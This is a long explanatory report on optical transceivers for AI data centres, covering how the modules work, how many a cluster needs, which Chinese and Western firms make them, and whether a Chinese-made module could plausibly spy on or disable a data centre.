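# Securing AI hardware supply chains: optical transceivers, domestic production and the compute race with China

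## What do optical transceivers do, and why does an AI data centre need so many?

An optical transceiver is a small module that converts electrical signals to light and back. It plugs into a server or network switch, and a glass fibre connects it to a second module at the other end of the link. Telecoms companies have used these modules for decades, but data centres now spend far more than they do on optical parts. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) puts first-quarter revenue at $7.7 billion for data centres, more than double the year before, and $2.0 billion for telecoms.

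Artificial intelligence explains most of the growth. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of accelerators at once (chips built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia GPUs), and these chips exchange intermediate results many times a second. Chinese firms make most of the optical transceivers that carry this traffic, while the United States and its allies lead in accelerators. Each side wants to stop depending on the other while keeping the other dependent, so transceivers, which cost roughly $1,000 each, have become a trade policy issue.

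### The path of a single bit

Suppose an accelerator in one rack computes a number and must send it to an accelerator in another. Each bit of that number starts as a voltage on the chip. Short copper traces carry the bits to a network card, which packs them into addressed packets. The card sends the packets in a few very fast streams, called lanes, to a metal socket that holds the transceiver. At current speeds, each pulse on a lane takes one of four voltage levels, so it carries two bits.

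Inside the module, the signal first reaches the digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that cleans it up and encodes it. The signal needs cleaning up because even a short run across a circuit board blurs pulses this fast. On the switch side, the run from chip to socket is 15 to 30 centimetres, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a technical guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026).

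The cleaned signal then drives a modulator, which dims and brightens a steady laser beam in step with the voltage, so four voltage levels become four levels of brightness. Some modules combine the laser and modulator on one chip of indium phosphide, the semiconductor used to make most high-speed communication lasers. Others use silicon photonics, in which a separate laser feeds modulators etched into silicon.

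The light travels through the fibre to a second module, where a photodetector turns it into a tiny current, an amplifier strengthens the current, and the DSP recovers the bits. Every module contains both a transmitter and a receiver, which is why it is called a transceiver. In a common design, each port has eight fibres, four for sending and four for receiving. If the second module is plugged into a switch, the switch chip reads the packet's address and passes the packet to another port, where the signal is converted to light again.

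### Where copper stops

Copper cables cost less than optics, run cooler and fail less often, so engineers use them wherever the distance is short enough. But a wire weakens fast signals more than slow ones, and signals leak between neighbouring wires. As a rule of thumb, each doubling of the data rate halves the length over which a copper wire delivers a clean signal, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* (2025).

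Patel and Nishball's *100,000 H100 Clusters* (2024) estimates that copper cables reach less than 3 metres in clusters of Nvidia's H100, the main training chip of 2024. Those cables carried 100 gigabits per second per lane. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, Patel and colleagues put the limit at 2 metres. Nvidia's *800Gbps XDR (200G-PAM4) Transceivers, Copper Cables, and Fiber Parts List* omits plain copper cables at that speed as "too short", but includes copper cables with built-in amplifiers.

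Two metres is about the height of a rack, so copper connects the chips within a rack and optics connect one rack to another. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*, counted 5,184 copper cables inside it, which let the 72 chips work almost as one large chip. Each accelerator can send 7,200 gigabits per second over this internal network. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the launch that using optics instead would have taken another 20 kilowatts per rack.

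Links between racks are slower and longer than those inside a rack. Each accelerator has one network card for them, running at 400 or 800 gigabits per second, at most a ninth of the speed inside the rack. The links range from several metres to the length of a campus, and different grades of module cover different distances. In 2024 the cheap grade reached about 50 metres, while modules that reached 500 metres to 2 kilometres could cost two and a half times as much, by Patel and Nishball's figures. When Nvidia unveiled its copper-filled rack that year, some investors sold shares in optics companies because they expected demand to fall. They had confused the network inside the rack with the one between racks. The rack still has 72 ports for links to other racks, one per accelerator, the same ratio as in the previous generation.

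An AI data centre needs more transceivers per server than an ordinary cloud data centre. A server that delivers web pages needs one network port, while an AI server needs at least one for each accelerator. According to Nvidia figures analysed by The Next Platform, a conventional cloud data centre has just under 140,000 transceivers, and an AI data centre with 100,000 servers has 2.4 million.

### Speed classes

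The industry sorts modules by how much data they carry each second: 400G, 800G, 1.6T and, in development, 3.2T, where G stands for gigabits and T for terabits. Designers increase a module's capacity by adding lanes or making each lane faster. An 800G module may have eight lanes of 100 gigabits or four of 200, and a 1.6T module has eight of 200.

800G modules made up most of the high-speed modules (400G and above) shipped in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cignal AI, and their volumes were more than three times those of a year earlier. The 1.6T class has moved past its trial stage. Shipments grew 50% in a single quarter, nearly all the modules used silicon photonics, and Cignal AI expected more than 10 million units to ship over the year. Older 400G modules still sell. *Global Optical Transceiver Market Strategic Audit 2026* describes 3.2T modules as pre-commercial and forecasts mass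 deployment only after 2028.

Total shipments have grown very fast. The research firm TrendForce counted just over 20 million modules of 400G and above in all of 2024, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026). Cignal AI counted almost 20 million in the first three months of 2026. The two firms may define their categories differently, but a roughly fourfold rise in the pace of shipments is too large to be due to definitions alone.

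### Counting the modules

A switch has a fixed number of ports, so a large cluster needs several tiers of switches. Accelerators connect to leaf switches, leaf switches to spine switches, and spine switches to core switches. Engineers call the network non-blocking if all the accelerators can send at full speed at once, whatever the destination. This requires each leaf and spine switch to have as much capacity to the tier above as to the tier below.

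According to Patel and colleagues, the largest such network with *k* ports per switch and *L* tiers connects 2 × (*k*/2)^*L* accelerators. Three tiers of 64-port switches can therefore connect up to 65,536 accelerators, and three tiers of 144-port switches up to 746,496. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need three tiers of 144-port switches or four tiers of 64-port switches.

Since each tier of switches has as much capacity going up as coming down, it adds about one link per accelerator. *NVIDIA NVL72 GB200/GB300 Systems*, a cabling guide from the fibre maker Corning, describes a block of 1,152 accelerators with 1,152 links to the leaf switches, 1,152 from leaf to spine and 1,152 from spine to core. Three tiers therefore need three links per accelerator. Each optical link needs a module at each end, which makes six modules per accelerator and 600,000 for a cluster of 100,000. Nvidia's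 own scenario has the same ratio, with 2.4 million modules for 400,000 GPUs.

The calculation assumes that every link is optical, that each module serves a single link and that the network is non-blocking at every layer of switches. It also leaves out spares and the separate, smaller network that connects the cluster to storage and the outside world. Real clusters depart from most of these assumptions, usually in ways that reduce the number of modules.

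Twin-port modules, which put two ports in one shell, reduce the count most. In the GB200 design that Corning describes, each accelerator has a single-port module at its own end, and all the switches use twin-port modules. Five of the six link ends per accelerator are at switches and need only half a module each, so each accelerator needs three and a half modules in total. Some operators also place the leaf switches close enough to the servers to use copper. Patel and Nishball calculated that this would replace 98,304 transceivers in a cluster of about 100,000 H100s, though it gets harder with each new generation because copper's reach shortens.

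| Three-tier, non-blocking design | Modules per accelerator | Modules for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| All links optical, one link per module | 6 | 600,000 |
| All links optical, twin-port modules in switches | 3.5 | 350,000 |
| Twin-port modules in switches, copper from accelerator to leaf | 2 | 200,000 |

Operators can save more by installing fewer links in the network's top tier. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that no one built fully nonblocking networks for very large clusters because the optics would cost too much. Meta, for example, had linked islands of accelerators at a seventh of the speed available within each island. Some newer designs add links instead. For GB300 racks on Ethernet, Corning shows two 400G links per accelerator rather than one. So 600,000 transceivers is a fair round number for the most generous design, and a real cluster of that size could plausibly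 use half as many.

*China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, gives a much smaller figure of nearly 18,500 modules for a single Nvidia GB200 cluster. It does not give the number of accelerators, but two standard designs come very close to its figure. Corning's largest example joins 16 blocks of 1,152 accelerators, and one module per accelerator makes 18,432 modules. The largest layout in Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* has 9,216 accelerators, and one link per accelerator, with a module at each end, also makes 18,432. If the figure is based on either design, it covers only the bottom of the network and leaves out the tiers above.

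If the think tank's figure is a full count, the cluster must be smaller, between about 3,100 and 5,300 accelerators at the ratios in the table's first two rows. Nvidia's Eos supercomputer shows that this is possible. LightCounting (2024), a market research firm, estimated that Eos had 44,032 ports, only 5,120 of them on its servers. About 22,000 twin-port modules would fill all the ports. The near-exact match with 18,432 makes a partial count more likely, but without published working, the match could be a coincidence. Either way, scaling the figure up would not give a reliable estimate of national demand.

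According to the same commentary, a typical AI data centre has millions of transceivers. At six per accelerator, a site needs roughly 170,000 accelerators to have even one million, so the claim fits the largest sites better than typical ones.

### Moving the optics next to the chip

These modules use a lot of power. Patel and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GB300 accelerators draws 435 megawatts, including 17 megawatts for the transceivers. Much of the transceivers' power is used to send signals across the circuit board and repair them in the DSP. Co-packaged optics avoids this problem by putting the optical parts beside the switch or processor chip instead of in a plug-in module.

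Co-packaging cuts the electrical path to almost nothing, so it can do without the digital signal processor (DSP), the module's housing and the front-panel socket. Patel and colleagues estimate that an 800G plug-in module uses 16 to 17 watts, while the co-packaged equivalent uses 4 to 5 watts.

The rest of the optical hardware stays. The switch still needs modulators and photodetectors, now on a small chip called an optical engine. It still needs lasers, though The Next Platform reports that Nvidia's design uses less than a quarter as many. Many fibres must still line up precisely with the optical parts. NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain* lists 18 optical engines, 36 laser inputs and 324 optical connections on one of Nvidia's switch packages. The delicate assembly work therefore remains, but it moves from the module factory to where the switch is assembled, which may change who does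 it.

Nvidia has started with co-packaged switches, and the network cards at the accelerator end still take plug-in modules. In the worked example, using co-packaged switches on all three tiers would remove five of the six modules per accelerator, cutting the total from 600,000 to 100,000.

Buyers have still been slow to adopt co-packaged optics. Networking accounts for a modest share of a cluster's cost and power use, so the change saves only about 3% of total cluster cost and 2% of power on a three-tier network, according to Patel and colleagues. Switches with more ports could flatten the network to two tiers and raise the savings to 7% and 4%. With plug-in modules, a technician can replace a failed unit in moments, and a buyer can make several suppliers compete. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling AI Data Centers with XPO Optics* (2026) adds that co-packaging makes testing and repair more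 complex and forces buyers to fix their choice of optics earlier. It was written by engineers promoting a denser type of plug-in module, but SemiAnalysis raises much the same concerns about repair.

The first large installation of co-packaged switches came only in November 2026. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the cloud company Lambda used them to connect more than 10,000 accelerators in Quebec. Cignal AI expects a modest start in 2026 and tens of millions of ports a year by 2030, as the technology spreads to the links inside racks, where copper is reaching its limit. For now, a company building an AI data centre needs large numbers of plug-in modules.

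### How a cheap part idles an expensive one

During training, accelerators compute, exchange results and wait for the exchange to finish before they continue, so a chip that cannot reach the others cannot take part. Patel and Nishball explained in 2024 that each accelerator in Nvidia's systems had a single network card and no other route to the rest of the cluster. Because chips within a server also split up each calculation, one failed transceiver removed the whole server from the training run. They warned that in a GB200 rack, one failure could remove all 72 accelerators.

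Failures of this kind are routine in large clusters. Patel and Nishball calculated that a new cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have its first link failure after about 26 minutes, even if each link from card to switch lasted five years on average. Operators cope by keeping spare servers running and spare parts on site, and better software can limit how much work is lost.

A shortage is harder to work around, because there are no spares. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) warns that a missing batch of transceivers can leave accelerators worth billions of dollars idle. The damage depends on which links are missing. If there are too few modules between the upper tiers of the network, the cluster still runs, but more slowly. A rack with no links to other racks can still run smaller jobs on its internal copper network, as long as it has a connection to the outside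 world, but it cannot join the large training run its owner bought it for.

Transceivers cost far less than the servers they connect, so even a small shortage can hold up much more expensive equipment. Patel and Nishball put the servers for a 100,000-accelerator cluster at more than $4 billion in 2024, or about $40,000 per accelerator, and Patel and colleagues assume about $1,000 for a 1.6T module. If 5% of the accelerators in that cluster lacked the module at their own end of the link, a shortage of about $5 million of optics would hold up some $200 million of servers.

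## Who makes the modules and the parts inside them?

No single country makes a whole high-speed transceiver. American and Japanese companies make most of the fast lasers, two American companies supply most of the digital signal processors (DSPs), and Chinese companies make many of the small optical parts and assemble most of the finished modules. American buyers therefore depend on China for final assembly, and the Chinese assemblers need the most advanced chips from the United States and Japan.

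### Wafers and lasers

Production starts when a supplier grows a crystal of indium phosphide and slices it into thin discs called substrates. A laser maker or a specialist firm deposits very thin layers of related materials on each disc, a step called epitaxy. The laser maker then etches thousands of lasers into the layers and cuts the disc into chips.

Three companies make most of the indium phosphide substrates: Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals in Japan, and AXT, an American company with factories in China. Chinese export controls can therefore affect lasers made in other countries. TrendForce warned, in comments carried by the trade publication I-Connect007, that tighter Chinese exports of indium phosphide wafers would worsen existing shortages.

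Modules at 400G and above mostly use one of two kinds of laser. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) has a built-in modulator. Each lane needs its own EML, so an 800G module with eight lanes has eight. Silicon photonics modules use a continuous-wave laser, which is separate from the modulator and can serve several lanes.

These chips are cheap, with a 100G EML costing $8.10 on average in 2025, according to *Industry Overview*, a market study that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan wrote for a Chinese component maker's share listing. At that price, the eight in an 800G module would cost about $65. The price fell until 2023, then rose by about a fifth in two years as AI demand exceeded supply.

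In 2025, three US companies (Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent) and two Japanese companies (Sumitomo Electric and Mitsubishi Electric) earned about nine-tenths of open-market revenue from lasers for modules at 400G and above. The largest Chinese supplier earned about 4%.

Cignal AI writes that companies make most high-end lasers outside China, but an anonymous networking equipment vendor says in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* that "most lasers come through China". They can both be right if the vendor meant that lasers pass through China, not that they are made there. A Chinese factory may install an American or Japanese laser in a module and ship the module abroad, so a buyer of finished equipment receives the laser from China.

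The evidence suggests that China does not make most high-speed lasers, if that is what the vendor meant. Counterpoint Research and Caixin Global describe Chinese module makers as reliant on American and Japanese suppliers for these chips. Caixin Global also reports that Beijing wants Chinese firms to supply 45% of high-end 200G EMLs by 2028, which suggests that they now supply a smaller share.

The Western lead is narrower in continuous-wave lasers, which are simpler because they have no built-in modulator. One Chinese supplier already has nearly a quarter of open-market sales of the continuous-wave lasers used in high-speed silicon photonics modules. Silicon photonics is dominant in 1.6T modules, so the industry is moving towards the kind of laser that Chinese firms make best.

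### Signal processors and passive parts

Chinese module makers have fewer alternatives when they buy DSPs. Counterpoint Research describes Broadcom and Marvell, both American, as a duopoly in high-speed DSPs. MaxLinear, a smaller American supplier, has delayed production of its DSPs for 1.6T modules, according to Cignal AI. Chinese designers lag far behind in advanced DSPs, and Caixin Global presents this as a harder problem for Beijing than lasers.

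China is much stronger in passive parts, which guide light without using power. These include connectors, fibre arrays that line up fibres with the chip, and isolators that stop light from reflecting back into the laser. Cignal AI notes that, unlike high-end lasers, passive parts and packaging come largely from China.

Many firms supply optical components. Frost & Sullivan ranked them in 2025, counting passive parts and some active ones, such as light sources. The top five were all Chinese but together had only 25.4% of the market. The leader had 11.7% and appears from its description to be TFC Optical, which supplies Innolight and Nvidia. A buyer could probably replace any one of these companies, but export controls could affect all the Chinese suppliers at once.

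### Assembly and testing

At the last stage, a factory mounts the lasers on small carriers and aligns each beam with the lens, waveguide or fibre it must enter. It then fixes the parts in place, adds the circuit board and DSP, and tests the module. A tiny misalignment loses light, so profits depend heavily on yield, the proportion of modules that pass testing.

Cignal AI considers this the hardest stage to expand. Lasers are also scarce, but their makers are already adding capacity. Customers must approve a new assembly line before they buy much of its output, and Frost & Sullivan says qualification usually takes one to two years for optical products.

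Zhongji Innolight, usually called Innolight, is the largest module maker. Cignal AI estimates Innolight's data-centre optical revenue at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $1.1 billion for Eoptolink, the next largest. Other Chinese suppliers include Accelink, HG Genuine, Source Photonics and Cambridge Industries Group. LightCounting ranks seven Chinese companies among the world's ten largest module makers, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*.

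Coherent is the largest American module maker. Lumentum sells far more lasers than modules, and Applied Optoelectronics had $81 million of data-centre optical revenue in the quarter, about a thirtieth of Innolight's. Nvidia also sells modules but relies heavily on Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer with factories in Thailand, to build them. Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) lists Nvidia, Eoptolink and Coherent as the companies closing in on Innolight in 800G shipments.

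### Why the published shares differ

Estimates of Chinese firms' market share range from just over half to nearly three-quarters. The best-known figures measure different things.

| Source | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Innolight about 27%, Chinese firms about 60% | Revenue from data-centre transceivers, 2025 |
| Counterpoint Research | Chinese firms nearly two-thirds | Number of modules |
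| Cignal AI | Innolight 34%, Chinese firms about 60% | Revenue from data-centre optical components, first quarter of 2026 |
| TrendForce, in I-Connect007 | Chinese firms about 56% | Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 |
| LightCounting, in The Next Web | Innolight and Eoptolink over 60% | Modules at 800G and above |

The two figures for Innolight differ mainly because they cover different periods. Cignal AI put Innolight's share at 25% in the first quarter of 2025 and 34% a year later, so an average of 27% for 2025 is about right.

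If Chinese firms sell nearly two-thirds of the modules but earn 60% of the revenue, their average price is roughly 20% to 25% below that of other suppliers. They may not be charging less for identical products, since selling a larger share of slower modules would also lower their average price.

TrendForce's 56% measures production capacity, which can differ from sales. TrendForce also estimates that Innolight, Eoptolink, Cambridge Industries Group and other exporters to North America have 46% of world capacity. That figure is more useful for American buyers because it roughly measures how much production the United States would have to replace if it stopped buying from these companies.

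A second *Industry Overview* by Frost & Sullivan, written for a module maker's share listing, ranks suppliers by 2025 revenue in three overlapping groups. It replaces their names with letters, but the largest are easy to identify from their descriptions and revenues. For example, the 24.8 billion yuan listed for "Company B" matches the 24.84 billion that The Bamboo Works' *Optical communications leader Eoptolink plans Hong Kong listing* gives for Eoptolink.

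| Modules counted | Innolight | Eoptolink | Coherent | Eight largest Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All speeds, including telecoms | 23% | 15% | 13% | 57% |
| 400G and above | 29% | 18% | 8% | 62% |
| 800G and above | 39% | 21% | 8% | 73% |

Innolight and Eoptolink together have 60% of the market at 800G and above, almost the same as LightCounting's figure. *From optical modules to chips*, a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, also cites LightCounting for a share of over 60%, but that is the combined share of the whole market held by the seven Chinese companies in the top ten.

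New AI clusters mostly use the fastest modules, so the bottom row best shows how much AI data centres depend on Chinese suppliers. Sales within China inflate the Chinese share in that row only slightly. Counterpoint Research estimates that leading Chinese makers earn over 90% of their 800G and 1.6T revenue abroad. Even if Chinese suppliers met all of China's demand, they would still have about 70% of the market outside China.

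The sources disagree about second place. Counterpoint Research puts Coherent ahead of Eoptolink in 2025, with about 17% of data-centre transceiver revenue. Frost & Sullivan puts Eoptolink ahead at every speed, and Cignal AI puts it clearly second by early 2026. Eoptolink was growing so much faster that any lead Coherent had in 2025 has probably gone.

### How Chinese firms won the assembly stage

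Innolight was an unlikely company to become a leading module maker. Liu Sheng, an engineer educated in the United States, founded it in Suzhou in 2008, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026). CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company, bought a stake in 2016, though the parent no longer owns any of Innolight. After that investment, Innolight merged with Zhongji Equipment, which started out in washing machine motors.

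Equipment makers such as Cisco had traditionally resold modules with their switches at a markup. Innolight gained an early advantage by selling directly to cloud companies, which bought in large volumes and had the engineers to test modules themselves. Eoptolink, also founded in 2008, and HG Genuine later followed the same strategy, according to LightCounting's *LightTrends Newsletter*.

Lightwave's *Innolight named as the #1 optical transceiver supplier of 2023* reports LightCounting's view that Chinese vendors rose in the rankings after an "exodus" of Japanese and American suppliers. Intel ranked ninth in 2022 and was not in the top ten in 2023. Lumentum also left the module business and returned only recently, by buying Cloud Light.

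Profit margins help explain these exits. Cignal AI writes that Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent already sell the highest-margin components and have little interest in making modules. Assembly margins can be modest, at least for smaller firms. A Wuhan company that ranks eleventh in the world reports a gross margin of 24.4% for 2025 in the *Business* chapter of its draft listing document. The American companies made a reasonable commercial choice, but it left them with little assembly capacity when AI demand arrived.

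The companies that stayed grew quickly. Frost & Sullivan's growth rates imply that between 2023 and 2025, transceiver revenue rose about eightfold at Eoptolink, nearly fourfold at Innolight and by half at Coherent. LightCounting had not foreseen this when it published its ranking for 2022. It thought then that Cisco and Huawei might lead the market by the end of the decade.

DIGITIMES's *Why China's AI optical-module dominance is Washington's next target* (2026) attributes the rise of Chinese makers to low costs, fast volume production and closely integrated supply chains. The evidence for speed is good. The Wuhan company's annual capacity for modules at 800G and above rose from 600,000 at the end of 2025 to 1.6 million four months later. Xinhua reports that Chinese makers' delivery times have fallen from 12 weeks to eight or fewer.

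LEDinside's *ZJ Innolight Debuts on HKEX in Record IPO* reports that Innolight will use part of the proceeds of its July 2026 Hong Kong listing to add capacity for an estimated 50 million high-end modules a year within three years. In early 2026, the whole industry was shipping modules of 400G and above at a rate of about 80 million a year.

Nearby suppliers also help, because a factory that can get a modified part from across town can fix a production problem faster than one that must wait for a shipment. Xinhua describes dense clusters of component makers around Wuhan and the Yangtze and Pearl river deltas, and claims that local suppliers provide over 90% of what the industry there needs. The figure cannot be right by value for the most advanced modules, given where their DSPs and lasers come from. It is more plausible as a share of the number of parts, since most are things like housings,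 ceramic packages and lenses.

Low wages probably matter less than they once did. Counterpoint Research compares Innolight to Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and argues that Innolight's advantage now lies in combining parts, managing heat and achieving high yields at scale. Innolight and Eoptolink have also gained market share while shifting much of their production for American customers to Thailand, which would be hard to explain if their success depended on being in China.

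Customer approval makes the lead hard to reverse. According to Frost & Sullivan, a new supplier typically needs several years of testing and trial deployments before it wins large orders. Cloud companies rarely replace a supplier they have approved, and they often develop the next generation of modules with it.

### What Chinese module makers need from abroad

Innolight and its American customers depend on each other, but Innolight is more dependent. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned about 12 billion yuan in the United States, or 61.7% of its revenue, according to The Next Web. The Wire China reports that five customers account for 75% of Innolight's revenue. Eoptolink earns 96% of its revenue from exports.

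Neither company could easily replace these sales at home. American cloud companies spend far more on AI infrastructure than Chinese ones do. Counterpoint Research adds that US export controls on AI chips keep Chinese operators on smaller clusters, which mostly use 100G and 400G modules. Frost & Sullivan estimates that China bought only about a quarter of the world's transceivers by value in 2025, while North America bought 38%.

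Innolight also relies on foreign DSPs and lasers for its fastest modules, so if Washington cut off supplies, production could stop even in factories outside US control. Innolight is preparing for shortages. LEDinside reports that the company has set aside about 15% of its listing proceeds to invest in suppliers of optical chips, components and raw materials, and about 25% for working capital and supply security, including stocks of wafers and lasers.

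Chinese makers have moved production abroad mainly in response to tariffs and trade tensions. Innolight has added capacity in Thailand and Indonesia and uses the brand TeraHop for its business outside China. The Wuhan company opened a factory in Penang, Malaysia, in 2022 and earned 67.9% of its 2025 revenue in North America. Huagong Tech, the parent of HG Genuine, has been expanding in Thailand, Vietnam, Hungary and South Korea, according to China Daily. Some American production has moved to China, and Coherent still has factories there.

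It is hard to say which modules are Chinese. Cignal AI gives the example of a module that is sold by TeraHop, a Chinese-owned company, and assembled in Malaysia. Its most advanced parts, a Marvell DSP and Lumentum optics, are American. Cisco could also put its own label on a module that Innolight made, and the buyer might then think of it as American.

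## Could a Chinese-made transceiver be used to spy on or disable a data centre?

Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, relays a Reuters report that US officials want to stop Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service at American data centres. Disruption is the most plausible of the three, because firmware that controls a module's laser can also switch it off, whereas stealing data or installing malware requires abilities that ordinary modules lack.

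No one has publicly documented a malicious Chinese transceiver. Fusion Worldwide, an electronics distributor, writes that there is no publicly reported case of a Chinese transceiver supplier gaining access to customers' data. The OECD's *Trump Administration Plans Ban on Chinese Data Center Components*, an entry in an automated incident database, classifies the danger as a hazard because no one has reported actual harm. The lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety, since a hidden function could lie dormant for years and a government that found one might keep it secret.

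### What a module can see and control

A module has two connections to its host, the switch or server it plugs into. One carries the traffic at full speed. The other is a slow link that the host uses to manage the module, generally under a standard called the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS).

OIF's *CMIS* (2025), a guide from the industry body that maintains the standard, describes this link as a two-wire connection controlled by the host. The host uses it to read the module's serial number, temperature and alarms, change settings such as laser power, and load new firmware. The module can respond to requests, but it can initiate only signals on a few fixed pins, such as an interrupt that alerts the host to a fault. The host can access 256 bytes of the module's memory at a time, though advanced modules have thousands of registers.

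A microcontroller inside the module runs the firmware that answers these requests and controls the laser. A Chinese manufacturer could alter this firmware at the factory or in a later update, but it could not install the update itself. An OIF seminar (2024) explains that the host passes new firmware to the module in command messages, so the data centre's operator decides when to install it. Cignal AI similarly points out that a transceiver has no external management connection and that the equipment managing it is not Chinese.

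Cellular modules, which connect machines to mobile networks, are much more exposed than transceivers. Their makers keep remote access to send updates over the air, according to FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Two Chinese firms have nearly half the world market and could in theory use that access to shut down the machines that contain their modules.

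Someone could reach a transceiver by hiding an instruction in the traffic that passes through it. But a standard module would need extra logic to recognise the instruction, because its DSP recovers the bits without working out which are an address and which are part of a file.

### Stealing data

To steal data, a module would have to pick out something valuable, copy it and send it somewhere. The volume of traffic makes this hard. An 800G module at full load carries 100 gigabytes a second in each direction, or about 8.6 petabytes a day. Cignal AI writes that transceivers cannot store or analyse data, particularly at these speeds.

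Some unusual modules can, at low speeds, be used both to spy on and to disable a data centre. The blog post *Ghost in the ethernet optic* (benjojo, 2022) describes a Russian-made module, bought for about $150, that contains a small Linux computer. The module can copy packets of a chosen type to that computer and, with extra software, forward selected traffic to a remote address. The owner can use these features for monitoring, but they would also be useful to a spy.

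However, that module carries only 1 gigabit per second, and its computer handles at most 125 megabits per second. An 800G module carries 6,400 times as much as that computer can handle. The Russian module is also noticeably longer than a normal one, and its case reached 55 to 60°C.

*FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more capable design, with a reprogrammable chip inside a 10-gigabit module. It could filter and alter packets as they pass, and a more ambitious version could generate its own traffic. The target power draw is the 1 to 3 watts that an ordinary module of that type uses. The prototype's chip has 13.3 megabits of internal memory, enough to hold about 1.3 milliseconds of traffic at 10 gigabits per second but only 17 microseconds at 800.

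A spy might need only a password or encryption key, which takes up a few bytes. The module would still have to pick it out of the traffic at full speed and send it out. Most modules in an AI cluster connect accelerators to each other, on a different network from the one that reaches the outside world, so stolen data would have to cross between the two through equipment that the operator controls. The equipment vendors who spoke to Fierce Network suspected that Washington's real aim was to remove a supply chokepoint, partly because stealing data through transceivers is so difficult.

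The Chinese assembler buys the DSP, the chip that handles the data, usually from an American company. To read the traffic, the assembler would have to subvert that chip or add another to a hot and crowded circuit board, where an inspector might find it.

Link encryption is the best protection against data theft. The usual method, Media Access Control security (MACsec), encrypts each Ethernet frame (a packet with its local addressing) before it leaves one device and decrypts it at the next. If the switch or network card does the encryption, the transceiver can collect only each frame's local addresses, size and timing.

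Cignal AI writes that hyperscalers specify MACsec encryption in many cases. Irrational Analysis, in *[Market Memo] Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, claims that the host encrypts all data. Irrational Analysis, a pseudonymous investor in semiconductor companies, probably overstates this, because MACsec works only on Ethernet and many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a different kind of network.

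It also matters which device encrypts the data. In June 2026, OIF (2026) announced a project on MACsec for 1.6T modules in which the module's own DSP does the encryption. This would protect against someone tapping the fibre, but not against the module itself, which receives the data before encryption. An operator that distrusts the module's manufacturer has to encrypt in the switch or network card.

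### Installing malware

A malicious module could try to infect its host through the management link. The host's software reads whatever the module sends back, so a flaw in that software might let a malformed response run as code. The newsletter Irrational Analysis says the module would have to store the malicious code, deliver it through a narrow set of registers during normal operation, and defeat the key-based authentication in the latest version of CMIS. It concludes that this could succeed only against an incompetent operator.

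Storing and delivering the code would be hard. Authentication would do little to stop the manufacturer, though, because it only confirms who made a module. A module that Innolight had altered would still pass as genuine.

MITRE's *Module Firmware*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists malicious firmware in add-on hardware as a way to attack industrial control systems. It warns that such hardware may have weaker integrity checks than the main device. Its example is an Ethernet card, which is far more capable than a normal transceiver because it can have its own processor, memory and operating system.

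The management link may become a better route for malware. OIF promotes CMIS partly because one generic driver can manage modules from many makers. Shared software should have fewer bugs, but any remaining flaw would affect many hosts. OIF is also working on an Ethernet-based management link, which would be faster than the two-wire link and probably harder to secure.

A module could also try to alter software or data in transit. Picarsic and de La Bruyère warn in Real Clear Defense's *Electro-Industrial Stack Vulnerabilities* (2026) that Chinese makers could use firmware to introduce malicious code into AI training systems. They do not explain how or offer evidence that anyone has done it. The module would have to find the right packets, rewrite them at full speed and correct the checksums that receivers use to detect errors. MACsec in the host would defeat this, because the receiver discards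 any frame altered on the way.

### Disrupting the network

Sabotage avoids most of these difficulties. Firmware can turn off the laser or weaken its beam without reading any traffic, sending anything out or tampering with the DSP. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the link itself stops working. Picarsic and de La Bruyère call this a "kill switch", and the basic mechanism is plausible.

The danger is that a malicious function could disable thousands of transceivers at once, because large operators buy them in big batches with identical firmware. Operators can handle ordinary failures with spares because they are scattered, but in an attack, spares from the same supplier might fail too.

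If one supplier made half of the 600,000 modules in the earlier example cluster and all of its modules failed, 100 technicians taking two minutes per module would need 100 hours to replace them. Finding 300,000 working modules from other suppliers would be much harder.

To make the modules fail together, an attacker would need a way to trigger them. Modules that counted their own operating hours could fail without a signal, but those installed on different dates would fail on different days, and the operator might catch the problem early. A firmware update could carry the trigger, but a careful operator tests updates on a few modules first. A trigger hidden in the traffic would require extra logic in each module. A mass shutdown timed to a crisis is therefore harder than the term "kill switch" suggests, though still much easier than stealing data.

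Slow sabotage would be easier to hide. A module could cause occasional errors while reporting normal readings to its host. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst whom Schuman quotes, lists manipulated diagnostics among the risks. Large clusters have so many routine failures that an operator might not notice a few more, but a supplier whose modules kept failing would eventually stand out.

Inspection cannot rule out a trojan, a malicious function hidden in a product. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) explains that trojans usually wait for a trigger. They rarely activate, so a module can pass every normal test and still contain one.

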